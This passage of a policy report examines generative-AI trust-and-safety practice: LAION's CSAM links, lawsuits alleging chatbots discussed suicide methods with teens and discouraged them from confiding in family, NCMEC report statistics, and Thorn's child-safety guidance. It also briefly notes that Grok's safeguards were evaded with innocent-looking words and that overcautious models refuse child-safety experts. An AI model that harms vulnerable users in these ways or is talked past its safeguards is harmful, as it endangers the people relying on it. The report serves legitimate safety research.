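LAION used classifiers to screen its data for sexual and underage content, but links to known abuse images remained. About one in 1.8 million entries was suspected CSAM, so a percentage limit like the one in China's standard would not have caught it. A better test for CSAM is whether the developer matched every image against the available hash lists.

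LAION withdrew the list within days. In August 2024 it released a version without 2,236 links that child-protection organisations had helped it identify. Around the same time, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on LAION data, from the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Neither step affected copies that people had already downloaded. It is also unclear how much the images had changed what the models could do. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, but a generator can also produce such material without having trained on any. The discovery is therefore good evidence that the screening failed, but much weaker evidence about where later AI-generated abuse images came from.

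### Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

Most of what the public knows about chatbots and suicide comes from complaints filed by bereaved families, which contain allegations and selected extracts from conversations. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that the app had drawn him into an intense and sexualised relationship with a chatbot that failed to direct him to help. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling didn't establish any of them. In January 2026, the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle this and several similar cases, so the evidence wasn't tested at trial.

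The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened and the conversations continued. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November, stating that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards and broken its terms of use.

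Both accounts could be accurate. A chatbot can show a crisis line a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between, and someone who has repeatedly ignored it is unlikely to be helped by seeing it again. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. That admission is stronger evidence than either side's pleadings, though it doesn't show what caused this death.

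If the figure of 377 flags is right, detection worked at least partly and the response was the problem. The practice most clearly missing would then be account-level detection, because a pattern over months can justify a step that no single message would. It is harder to decide what that step should be. Suspending a suicidal teenager's account would be cruel, and alerting the police can be dangerous or drive people away. At the time, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls that can alert parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress.

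### Which practices failed

The table sets the three cases against the ten practices. The last column mostly depends on the families' allegations.

| Practice | Grok's image edits | LAION-5B | Self-harm lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written content policy | Present: the images broke the companies' rules | Weak: advice to use the data for research | Present |
| Training-data screening | Unknown: allegation in a lawsuit | Weak: classifiers missed known images | Not at issue |
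| Adversarial testing for abuse | Unknown, but innocent-looking words got past the safeguards | Irrelevant to a list of links | Weak, allegedly: a rushed release |
| Input and output filtering | Weak | Irrelevant | Weak: less reliable in long conversations |
| Labelling of generated content | Irrelevant: the harm did not depend on deception | Irrelevant | Present: notices that characters are not real |
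| Account-level detection and enforcement | Unknown | Irrelevant | Missing, allegedly |
| User reporting and appeal | Weak: victims had to find the images | Weak: no removal from downloaded copies | Of little use: the user was the person at risk |
| Referral and signal sharing | Weak: reports lacked detail | Came from outside researchers | Missing, allegedly |
| Transparency reporting | Weak: no count for the separate app | Irrelevant | Missing: no OpenAI figures until October 2025 |
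| Reviewer welfare | Unknown | Unknown | Irrelevant |

It is hard to show that better guidance would have prevented these failures. NIST had published its advice on filters and red teaming well over a year before xAI added the edit button, so another recommendation to filter would probably have changed little. Guidance might have made more difference to LAION, because few frameworks before 2023 mentioned hash matching for training data. There was also little public guidance on acting on repeated flags from one account. Researchers would have to compare similar companies that did and did not follow guidance to find out whether it prevents harm, and three cases chosen because something went wrong can't provide that comparison.

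It is seldom possible to calculate a failure rate from incidents either, because that requires counting all the occasions on which the failure could have happened, and only the company has that count for private conversations. Grok is an exception because it posted its images publicly, so outsiders could sample them. Access is limited even on X, though. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the company blocked the research group AlgorithmWatch's work on such images.

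In October 2025, OpenAI published one of the few relevant rates, estimating that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so about 1.2 million people a week may need a good answer. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them get a bad one. OpenAI also reported that its newest model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77%. The remaining 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for being hard.

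### Reports to the US clearinghouse

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation through its CyberTipline. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The breakdown for 2025, which also appears in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), gives a very different picture from the total.

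| What the 2025 reports concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of its training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM found in training data, other reports | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM by uploading a file with a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users using AI on a CSAM file without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |
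| A link to AI, but too little information to say what it was | over 133,000 |

Amazon's reports came from scans of its AI training data, not from people using its AI products. The company scanned images and videos from the public web before training on them, removed everything its software flagged and reported each item automatically. When people later reviewed the flagged files, 99.60% were false positives. Amazon confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 files as CSAM and retracted its reports of the other 1,093,671.

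A low threshold made sense for filtering training data, because losing a harmless picture does a developer almost no harm, but it made much less sense for choosing what to send to NCMEC, whose staff and police contacts have limited time. Amazon also left out the details anyone would have needed to act on its reports. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon told NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information for actionable reports. Amazon followed the advice to screen training data more thoroughly than most companies, and in doing so it made the referral system work worse.

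In July 2025, The New York Times reported that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) had received 485,000 AI-related reports of child sexual abuse material in the first half of that year, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. The public misread this figure for about six months. After Bloomberg uncovered the explanation, Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn pointed out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of the reports came from Amazon, and that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. She partly blames NCMEC's reporting form, which had a single "Generative AI" box that a company could tick for a newly generated image, an old image a user had uploaded to a chatbot, or a file in a training set. NCMEC replied that it was working on a more detailed form but depended on what companies chose to tell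 it.

Excluding Amazon, there were about 400,000 reports in 2025, around six times the total for 2024. Part of that increase is probably real, but other things changed too. OpenAI sent about 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier, according to MediaPost's *Amazon finds child sex abuse material*, and by then it had more users, more features that accept images and more capacity to review them. A 2024 US law also required companies to report child sex trafficking, and their reports on it rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC presents the rise as a more realistic view of a problem that already existed.

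Even among the reports about users, many may not involve a newly generated image. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 182,000 reports in which offenders possessed, generated or tried to generate AI CSAM. In about 145,000 of these, someone used AI on an existing abuse file without a text prompt. In many of those cases, a filter may have caught the upload before the model produced anything. The user would still have committed a serious crime, but the filter would have prevented a new image.

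Undercounting is also likely. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them in had marked only about 11,000. Pandey reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline whose analysts confirm each image, found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, up from 4,512 in all of 2025. The IWF's count is better evidence of growth than the tipline total, although it also depends on where analysts look.

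The quality of reports affects what the police can do with them. NCMEC names 12 companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to show where an offence had happened. Four of them sell or run generative AI: Amazon's AI division, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI. Reports from Amazon and xAI improved in early 2026. If the classmate's picture had been in one of these weaker reports, NCMEC could have passed the report to federal agencies but might not have known which local police force to contact.

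### What companies' own reports disclose

The Tech Coalition, an alliance of more than 60 technology companies against online child sexual exploitation, has written guidance on what an AI developer's transparency report should cover. The guidance, *Trust*, divides the contents into policies and practices, processes and systems, and outcomes. It is a fair standard for judging AI companies because the industry wrote it for itself. However, it covers only child safety and recommends reporting outcomes only "where appropriate and feasible".

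Amazon's 2025 report covers the first two parts well. It describes the company's ban on using its AI to harm minors, its scans of training data, its watermarks and its reporting channels. Its coverage of outcomes is uneven. It gives the false-positive rate of the training-data scan, which few companies publish, and the average time Amazon took to act on a hotline's notice (1.22 days). For its AI products, Amazon says only that it is "not aware of any instances" of its models generating CSAM. To assess that statement, a reader would also need to know how many prompts the filters blocked, how many accounts Amazon closed as a result, and how thoroughly it looked for such instances.

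Anthropic's totals for bans, appeals and reports to NCMEC are real outcomes, but readers can't use them to calculate how many bans were mistaken, because many people who lose an account never appeal. If a crime novelist were banned by mistake and moved to another chatbot instead of appealing, her ban would be counted as correct.

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish threat reports, which describe selected groups of abusers in detail. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scam operations in Southeast Asia. In August 2025, Anthropic described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that used its model Claude, among others, to help people write messages for romance scams. These reports are more useful to a fraud investigator than a table of totals because they describe how the abusers work, but they don't show what share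 of fraud the companies catch. OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out, but published neither number behind the ratio.

The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish how many complaints they received, how often they reversed a decision, how long decisions took and how often their automated tools made mistakes. Meta and YouTube have also estimated prevalence, the share of views that went to content that broke their rules. They check a random sample of views, including views of content that nobody reported, so the figure doesn't rise simply because a company detects more.

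An AI company could use much the same method to estimate the share of answers that break its policy. Reading a random sample of private conversations intrudes on users more than checking public posts does, and harmful conversations are rare, so the sample must be large. OpenAI's estimate for suicidal users suggests that companies can overcome both difficulties, at least if software does most of the reading.

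Figures on signal sharing have a similar weakness. The Tech Coalition's Lantern programme lets companies warn one another about abusers. In *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, Potapov, a vice president at the coalition, reports more than two million signals and 350,000 enforcement actions since the programme's launch. These figures show that companies use the programme, but not how many of the actions would have happened anyway or how many targeted the right person. Potapov also gives AI companies questions to ask themselves, including whether they could produce a transparency report today if a regulator asked for one. She writes that lacking clear answers to several of the questions is more common than most leadership teams would publicly admit.

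### Labels on political videos

The US midterm elections of November 2026 tested labelling in practice. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI, as Fortune reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026).

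The true share without a label could be higher, because researchers are more likely to miss a convincing video when it is unlabeled. Some omissions matter little. An unlabeled AI clip used in place of stock footage, for example, would mislead few voters. But campaigns also used AI for deepfakes, such as a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas.

The count covers notices that viewers can see, and the campaign decides whether to add them. A developer may have put an invisible watermark in the same file, but the watermark helps voters only if the site showing the video reads it and displays its own notice.

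## What practitioners report

People who do content safety work give fairly ordinary reasons why companies omit practices or struggle to adopt them. Trust-and-safety staff and responsible-AI staff use different words and often work in different departments. Filters take a lot of effort to choose and test. Reviewers are often exhausted, and some of their colleagues have lost their jobs. The evidence comes mainly from one expert meeting and three small studies, so it explains how these problems arise better than it shows how common they are.

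### Two fields doing overlapping work

On 19 November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. In their report on the meeting, *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) write that the fields of trust and safety and responsible AI are kept from sharing tools and methods by different terms, different lists of harms, and separate organisations, training and cultures. They present this as a shared judgement and give no figures or interviews to support it, but other studies support parts of it.

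François and colleagues point out that some AI researchers use "safety" to mean preventing accidents, while others mean steering a system towards particular values. AI risk lists also include a category called "content safety", but it covers only part of what a trust-and-safety team does. A trust-and-safety manager who asked for "safety testing" might therefore get a report on the model's answers to rude prompts, with nothing about thirty accounts requesting the same bank script.

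The two groups also differ in training. Shulruff and Menking learned what 27 of their 47 interviewees had studied. Eight named political science, six social work or psychology, and only five computer science. Responsible AI took many of its early methods from machine-learning researchers, so it's not surprising that the two groups describe the same abuse differently.

Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, note that many trust-and-safety jobs resemble responsible-AI jobs. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI systems, and 25 of them did more than one of these jobs. The same person might remove scams from a platform and also test a model for them, under rules written by two different departments.

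Trust-and-safety staff also struggle to get colleagues to listen while a product is still being designed. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said that other teams saw them as a cost, or as people who block new products. One recalled that at the start people think about "how great their product is, not how someone is going to destroy it".

### Why filters are hard to adopt

Participants at the convening paid particular attention to filters, because developers who build on open-weight models usually have to add their own, whereas most closed models offered through an API include some protection.

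François and colleagues compared 20 filtering tools. Thirteen worked only in English, one handled images as well as text, and two gave reasons for their decisions. These counts reflect the tools as of late 2024 and early 2025, and newer filters cover more languages and kinds of content.

The developers' other complaints are probably less outdated. They found little thorough guidance on choosing and installing a filter, and François and colleagues call this lack one of the major hurdles to adoption. Datasets for training models to be safer use different lists of harms, so a developer who combines two may have to relabel the examples. There was also no standard test across languages and types of content, so developers had to run their own. Researchers had to test Perspective API, a free Google tool that scores text for toxicity, to find that it appeared to block more content in German than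 in other languages.

A filter slows down answers and takes up memory, which matters most on cheap phones. If people start using the product differently, the developer may have to retrain both the filter and the main model. One compromise is to run a small, fast filter during conversations and a larger, slower one over the logs afterwards.

François and colleagues warn that a stock refusal can do harm in some high-risk situations, even when the block is correct. For example, a suicidal teenager who reads "I can't help you with this" learns only that the chatbot won't talk.

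The developers wanted a practical "cookbook" that would match filters to their product, language and legal obligations. They also wanted to adjust thresholds, write their own policies, set exceptions and see why a filter had blocked something. A framework's advice to use filters is little help to a developer who can't tell which of 20 tools to install.

The meeting's organisers have long argued that openness makes AI safer, and they have since launched ROOST, a project that builds free safety tools such as hash matching and review software. The complaints may well be accurate, but this group was always likely to conclude that more open tools are needed.

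### Different kinds of abuse need different defences

Kelley and colleagues held five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025 with 43 invited experts from companies, universities and civil society in 15 countries. Each workshop covered one field: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, or violent extremism.

All five groups thought generative AI helped both attackers and defenders, but they expected different consequences. The child-safety experts feared it would overwhelm their defences, which depend on recognising known images. One said some workloads were growing by "a couple of hundred percent" a year while resources stagnated. The scam experts were already using AI against scammers who also used it, and they expected the contest to continue on roughly equal terms. They wanted help tracing payments and communications, and more information from banks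 and phone companies. The election experts thought AI might add only modestly to problems that platforms had already failed to control.

Kelley and colleagues conclude that a defence that works in one field may fail in another, and that large platforms rely too much on the same staffing, policies and tools for everything. Their warning also applies to a general checklist like the ten practices. For example, account-level detection is the obvious defence against a fraud ring, but a student who makes one picture of a classmate leaves no pattern across accounts.

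Safeguards can also hinder defenders. A model that avoids every topic involving children will refuse both abusers and child-safety experts who want help sorting reports. Those experts may then turn to an open-weight model with weaker protections, which abusers can use as well. Kelley and colleagues suggest that AI companies give vetted defenders special access to their closed models, and that trust-and-safety experts help write the tests for those models.

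The study's optimism about defence should be discounted somewhat. In one exercise, the researchers asked participants to write an optimistic story, set two years ahead, about generative AI reducing harm in their field. The workshops took place in Google offices, and four of the five authors work for Google. The authors acknowledge that the design may have influenced responses, though they think open discussion counterbalanced this. Participants still criticised the industry, and some complained that speculation about future AI was drawing money and attention away from present abuse.

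### What reviewers are exposed to, and what helps them

Reviewer welfare is one of the practices that frameworks most often leave out. Zhang and colleagues studied it in more detail than anyone else discussed here. They ran their survey and 22 interviews between June and August 2023, then discussed the results with 14 people in two workshops.

Of the 67 people surveyed, 41 spent 30 to 40 hours a week reviewing or generating content, and 30 spent more than four hours a day on it at a stretch. Those who worked longer stretches tended to sleep worse, but the correlation was moderate (0.43) and doesn't establish whether the work caused the bad sleep. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, although some people described lasting effects, such as being unable to watch films that involve crimes against children.

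The nine red teamers in the survey had less exposure, a median of 15 hours a week, but they had to help produce the material. One interviewee read white supremacist blogs to learn their language, then used it in tests. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people became at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about it. The researchers call this moral injury, meaning distress from acting against one's values or witnessing something that violates them. A child-safety expert in Kelley and colleagues' workshops similarly described having to think like an abuser and then look at what the model made.

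Participants in Zhang and colleagues' own workshops were less convinced. Of the eleven proposed problems, moral injury was among the three they agreed with least. But only one participant identified as an AI tester, so the workshops were a poor check on a finding about red teamers.

Some practitioners don't use the counselling they are offered. All 67 people in the survey had access to professional support, but 19 had never used it, including four of the nine red teamers. One interviewee found therapy at work a waste because the sessions excluded problems from outside work, and another said that well-being sessions were "not for vendors". A woman told Shulruff and Menking that she could have taken sick leave but worried that if she stopped looking at the material, many more people would see it.

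Protective tools suit some people and hinder others. One person interviewed by Zhang and colleagues needed to see images in black and white, while another looked at them unfiltered to understand the context. A red teamer liked working from a list of prepared prompts because they found it reassuring not to have invented the abuse themselves.

Production targets can undermine these measures. Many workers said their employers measured them by hours worked or items reviewed. One workshop participant would probably have skipped a useful career event because it would have cut into "assigned production hours". A company could therefore provide all the counselling a framework asks for and still discourage workers from going. Zhang and colleagues make eight recommendations, including honest job descriptions, adjustable tools, continuing training and clearer career paths, but haven't tested them in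 a working organisation.

Shulruff and Menking interviewed more senior people between June 2023 and July 2024. Almost three quarters had at least ten years' experience, and most were or had been managers or directors. The interviewees relied more on colleagues and daily routines than on company wellness programmes. One team, for example, met every day during the first weeks of the Israel-Gaza conflict to talk through difficult customer conversations.

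The same material affected people differently, and one woman said her past experiences helped her cope with graphic content. Shulruff and Menking argue that employers should treat empathy as a professional skill, since staff use it to understand both sides of a dispute. They also argue that employers should stop leaving individuals to manage the strain alone.

Shulruff and Menking's interviewees most often said that they did the work to protect users. The researchers acknowledge that an earlier study by Denyer Willis, based on 64 interviews and observation, concluded that trust-and-safety professionals mainly protect their companies. Interviews alone are unlikely to settle the question, because few people would tell a researcher that their main purpose is to protect their employer.

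### Teams that are losing staff

Layoffs come up repeatedly in these accounts. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said that every department suffers, but trust and safety is "usually really gutted". Shulruff and Menking also summarise a study by Moran and colleagues of 20 professionals around the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, which found that job insecurity, extreme content and public misunderstanding all damaged the professionals' well-being.

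Interviews can't show how large the cuts were, and there are few public counts. X, which may be an extreme case, told Australia's eSafety Commissioner that after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, it cut its trust-and-safety staff by about 30% worldwide and its safety engineers by 80%.

Automation could lead to more staff cuts. An expert on hate and harassment in Kelley and colleagues' workshops imagined software handling the obvious hate speech and leaving people with coded language and ambiguous jokes. A manager comparing costs would then see cheap software catching the worst posts and expensive staff reviewing unclear ones, and could easily decide to dismiss the staff. Another participant pointed out that easy cases help train moderators, so automating them could also make it harder to prepare people for the difficult ones.

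Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said that offices outside the United States supplied much of a company's knowledge of other languages and cultures, but that senior managers mostly stayed in the US. An employee in India might share only three or four working hours a day with the people who made the decisions.

### Whether responsible AI should borrow from platforms

In *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) argue that people who write AI frameworks should use what other fields have worked out. They would start with international human rights, which provide a tested list of possible harms and decades of interpretation.

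Practitioners recommend the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a company judges a risk's severity by the number of people affected, the gravity of the harm and whether anyone can put it right. By that test, a fake nude picture of one classmate is serious despite having a single victim, because the harm is grave and nobody can reliably delete every copy.

Allison-Hope and colleagues draw other lessons from online safety. Abusers move between services, so each company sees only part of what they do. The paper therefore recommends that AI companies share threat intelligence, as social media companies already do about terrorism and child abuse. It also recommends keeping complaint channels open, partly because complaints reveal how risks are changing. Risk specialists should be involved throughout product development, it says, so that they no longer have to "catch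 up" after the main decisions, and the review process should allow for a decision not to launch.

Their evidence is professional experience. They chose ideas by a "repetition test", in which an idea qualified if experts often found themselves repeating it when giving advice. That is a reasonable way to collect practical wisdom, but advisers can also repeat bad advice for years. Google funded the first author's work, and the other four authors worked at Google when they contributed. Two of them also co-wrote the study of attackers and defenders, so the two papers' support for collaboration isn't independent.

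There are good reasons to be wary of copying social media platforms' safety practices. François and colleagues found that tools for matching known child abuse images require permission to use and can be difficult to deploy at scale, because they were designed for social media. Some participants in Kelley and colleagues' study thought the existing platform system was a failure even before generative AI. Applying human rights also involves hard choices. For example, a crime novelist's right to free expression can conflict with a potential victim's right to safety, and Allison-Hope and colleagues accept that the appropriate balance may vary by place and context.

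These objections apply more to the platforms' tools than to their procedures. An AI company can offer a public reporting form, let users appeal to a person and limit reviewers' exposure to harmful content without running a social media feed. All three procedures need staff, however, and a company that copies them without hiring anyone will have nobody to read the reports.

### What these samples can and cannot establish

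Interviews and workshops are good for finding problems that a checklist would miss, but they can't show how many companies have those problems. If a worker says that well-being sessions exclude vendors' staff, researchers learn of a gap in at least one workplace that they might never have found by reading only the company's policy.

The percentages are especially uncertain. Five of the nine red teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey had used professional support. Even with a random sample of nine, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 85%, and this sample wasn't random because the researchers recruited through companies, personal contacts and referrals.

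Shulruff and Menking also relied on events and referrals, and Kelley and colleagues invited known experts. These methods favour people who are well connected and still in the field. All but two of Shulruff and Menking's 47 interviewees still worked in trust and safety or a related role in the technology sector, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their sample may favour people who persevered. The people most harmed by the work may have left, so the studies may understate the harm. People with strong complaints may also be more willing to take part, which would lead the studies to overstate it.

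All three studies finished collecting evidence by January 2025, so they don't cover the effects of newer AI models or of laws that have taken effect since. None of them compared companies that brought trust-and-safety staff into AI development early with companies that didn't, so they can't show whether joining the two fields reduces abuse.

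## Building the practices into model development

Trust-and-safety specialists have written their own guidance for AI developers, and the most detailed comes from the child-protection nonprofit Thorn. Eleven companies have committed to Thorn's principles, but only four let Thorn publish an analysis of what they hadn't yet done. Thorn's guidance covers one kind of abuse, though a small company could adapt much of it to other kinds. The company would probably struggle most to find enough people to read what its filters flag.

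### What Thorn asks for at each stage

Thorn divides a model's life into three stages: develop, deploy and maintain. Each stage has three principles, and 23 measures put them into practice. For each measure, Thorn estimates the impact, indicates whether one organisation can carry it out alone, and lists the kinds of company it applies to. It rates 16 of the 23 as "significant" and suggests starting with those that can be done alone.

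At the develop stage, Thorn asks companies to avoid data sources known to contain CSAM, screen the rest for it and report any they find. Red teaming should continue throughout development. Findings from each round go back into training, so that prompts that produced abusive content are less likely to do so in the next version.

Thorn asks developers of open models in particular to keep depictions of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content, presumably because developers can't filter what a model produces once it is released. Thorn also suggests training an open model's image decoder, the part that produces the final pixels, to put a watermark in every picture, because anyone who runs the model can switch off separate software that labels the finished picture.

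Before deployment, the company assesses what the model can do. Thorn sorts image and video models into four categories:

- *Category 1:* the model can't generate CSAM.
- *Category 2a:* it can when a user explicitly asks.
- *Category 2b:* it can even when nobody asks.
- *Category 2c:* somebody has optimised it for that purpose.

No company should host a 2c model. Companies should not host a 2a or 2b model until the developer has fixed it. If a fix isn't practical, the company can offer the model only through its own service, where it can filter prompts and nobody can download the weights.

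Many developers can't legally test directly whether a model can generate CSAM. Thorn describes a possible workaround in which the developer connects the generator's output straight to a CSAM classifier and gets back a score without rendering an image. Its legality may depend on the country, so Thorn advises talking to a lawyer first.

A site that hosts thousands of other people's models may be unable to test each one. Thorn suggests that these sites require developers to answer child-safety questions in the model card, a short document that describes a model. One question is whether the training data mixed adult and child imagery, and why. Developers can lie, but the host can at least reject those who have no answer.

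The other deployment measures, most of them familiar from online platforms, are filters, reporting tools, warnings to people who ask for abuse material, and penalties for those who persist. Thorn adds that a company should not offer a service in languages in which it can't protect users. This rule is demanding because filters work unevenly outside English.

At the maintain stage, search engines delist "nudify" sites, hosts block known 2c models by their hashes, and companies check that their safeguards still work on each new release.

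Thorn covers almost all of the ten practices. Its coverage of transparency reporting is the weakest, because it lists this practice, along with outside audits, under "further opportunities" rather than among the 23 measures. Thorn presents appeals and support for reviewers as remedies for the side effects of moderation.

The guidance fits the fake picture of a classmate well if she is underage, but it wasn't written for the bank scam or the suicidal teenager. Thorn encourages readers to apply the measures to other harms but doesn't explain how. Launching in stages would help with any of these harms, but hash matching would do little against a scam script because the fraudster can reword it.

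### Who has committed and what they report

Thorn (2024) announced the commitments that April with nine companies: Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The first annual report, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), also covers Amazon and Invoke, which sells software for generating images with openly licensed models. Hugging Face helped to write the guidance but is not among the 11. *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) describes the video company Runway's approach as closely aligned with Thorn's principles, but Runway has not signed the commitments and so does not have to report its progress.

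Signatories could send Thorn a link to their own transparency reports, fill in a survey, or do both. Thorn didn't audit the survey answers, but signatories could let it compare those answers with their promises and publish the gaps. Only Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral have such an analysis. These four look worse than OpenAI, Google or Meta partly because they agreed to the comparison.

Several companies had substantial gaps in their practices. Civitai, a site where people share image models, didn't test whether new models could produce CSAM before hosting them. Invoke didn't check images that users uploaded against lists of known abuse material. Mistral had no filter for abusive output in its hosted service. Metaphysic, which makes effects for film studios, had done only two trial runs of red teaming.

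None of the four had checked whether its labels would survive an attempt to remove them. Devon Hopkins of Invoke said in Thorn's *TrustCon 2024 Panel* (2024) that removing metadata from a picture is "fairly trivial", and that he hadn't found a strong watermark that preserved the picture quality his business customers insist on.

Some figures that companies reported need careful reading. Invoke detected 3,302 abusive prompts and sent 3,302 reports to NCMEC. It had no filter on its outputs, so the number of reports doesn't show how many abusive images its users made. Invoke also said it knew of no abusive prompts that its monitoring had missed, but companies rarely learn about such prompts.

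Mistral counted 100% of its datasets as audited, but Portnoff and Simpson point out that this refers to its nudity filter, which may miss a sexualised picture of a clothed child. Google wrote more than 19,000 adversarial prompts and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024, but the annual report doesn't include a failure rate.

Civitai reported that it removed 282 models that could produce child abuse content, restored 15 of them after adding safeguards, and blocked 380 attempts to upload models optimised to produce it. But it still hosted versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which, according to the annual report, was the most popular base model among offenders on dark-web abuse forums as of November 2024.

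Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) concludes from the first year that its approach is effective when companies apply it rigorously. The evidence doesn't establish this, because nobody compared signatories with similar companies that hadn't signed. Hundreds of thousands of blocked prompts show only that filters are running. Thorn also sells detection software, which OpenAI uses, so it has a commercial interest in some of its recommendations.

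Thorn's list of remaining problems is more convincing, because it reflects less well on the project. Hardly any open-source releases had adopted labels that show where a picture came from. It also saw no meaningful safeguards against people using AI agents to automate sexual extortion, or using coding tools to build nudify apps.

Public commitments can help inside a company even if nobody audits them. Emily Cashman Kirstein, who leads child-safety policy at Google, said on the panel that getting approval to sign had drawn leaders' attention to the teams doing the work.

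Thorn is also trying to turn its guidance into a formal standard through IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standards. The working group voted in September 2025 to send its draft to a ballot. In 2026, IEEE's *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for Children* still listed the standard as a project.

### Two broader approaches

Unlike Thorn, the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership has five commitments that are the same for every company and cover every kind of harmful content and conduct. Each company chooses its own methods for meeting them. In AEI's *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety*, the partnership's director describes about 35 example practices under the commitments and stresses that other practices may work as well.

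This makes the framework better suited than Thorn's to addressing fraud or self-harm, and it treats transparency as a full commitment that includes notices to users and work with researchers. ISO's version also recommends ways to assess how well an organisation applies the framework. But the partnership wrote the framework in 2021 for digital services in general. It advises companies to involve their trust-and-safety staff in product development, but doesn't specify which dataset to scan or what to do with a category 2b model.

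Trust-and-safety specialists took the phrase "safety by design" from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The regulator's version has three principles: the provider is responsible for safety, users should control their own experience, and companies should be open about what they do. For example, a social network might by default prevent strangers from messaging children.

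The second principle fills a gap in Thorn's guidance, which mostly treats users as potential offenders. A teenager using a chatbot is more likely to need protection, and may need a private way to ask for help.

### How toolmakers handled borderline content

Rules on synthetic media are hard to apply to content that is unusual but not clearly harmful. The Partnership on AI published a framework for synthetic media in 2023, with separate advice for toolmakers, content creators and distributors. Claire Leibowicz of the partnership says in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?* that the framework took four years and drew on more than 100 viewpoints. In March 2024 the partnership published 11 case studies of the framework in use, covering itself and ten organisations that had backed the framework at its launch.

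Five of those organisations build generation tools: Adobe, OpenAI, D-ID, Respeecher and Synthesia. D-ID's case concerned a campaign against domestic violence that animated photographs of murdered women so that they appeared to speak. The women could not consent, so a rule requiring permission from the person shown would have forbidden the campaign. D-ID relied on their families' consent instead. This is reasonable for a campaign with known organisers, but it would be hard to apply to thousands of anonymous users.

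Respeecher, which clones voices, asks the voice's owner for permission. Synthesia makes videos in which lifelike avatars read a script, and it has restricted news-style videos to corporate customers. Such a video may serve a fake news channel even if each sentence in its script is harmless, so it makes sense to check who the customer is. All three companies dealt with hard cases at least partly by checking the people and the purpose behind a request, which a content filter can't do.

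Organisations using the same framework can reach different decisions. The BBC used AI to replace the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous so that they could speak anonymously. Canada's public broadcaster, CBC, considered using AI to hide a source's identity and decided against it. Both choices are defensible, and a company that writes a content policy should expect some disagreements like this. The sample of cases is also biased in the framework's favour, because the organisations chose which parts of their own work to describe.

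### A homework app built by 20 people

Suppose a 20-person company adapts an open-weight text-and-image model for a homework app used by teenagers. The limits below are also invented, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

The company makes its most useful safety decision before any technical work. Students need diagrams, maps and help with essays, but they don't need to edit photographs of classmates. The company therefore lets them photograph a worksheet for the model to read, but the image generator doesn't accept uploaded pictures or draw realistic people, so a student who asks for a Roman soldier gets a drawing. These limits remove most of the risk of fake nude pictures without the company having to collect anyone's consent.

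The product lead makes that decision and the safety lead has to approve it. The safety lead can also stop the launch, and the chief executive can overrule her only in writing, with reasons. In a company this small she may have a second job, but her pay in it shouldn't depend on the launch date.

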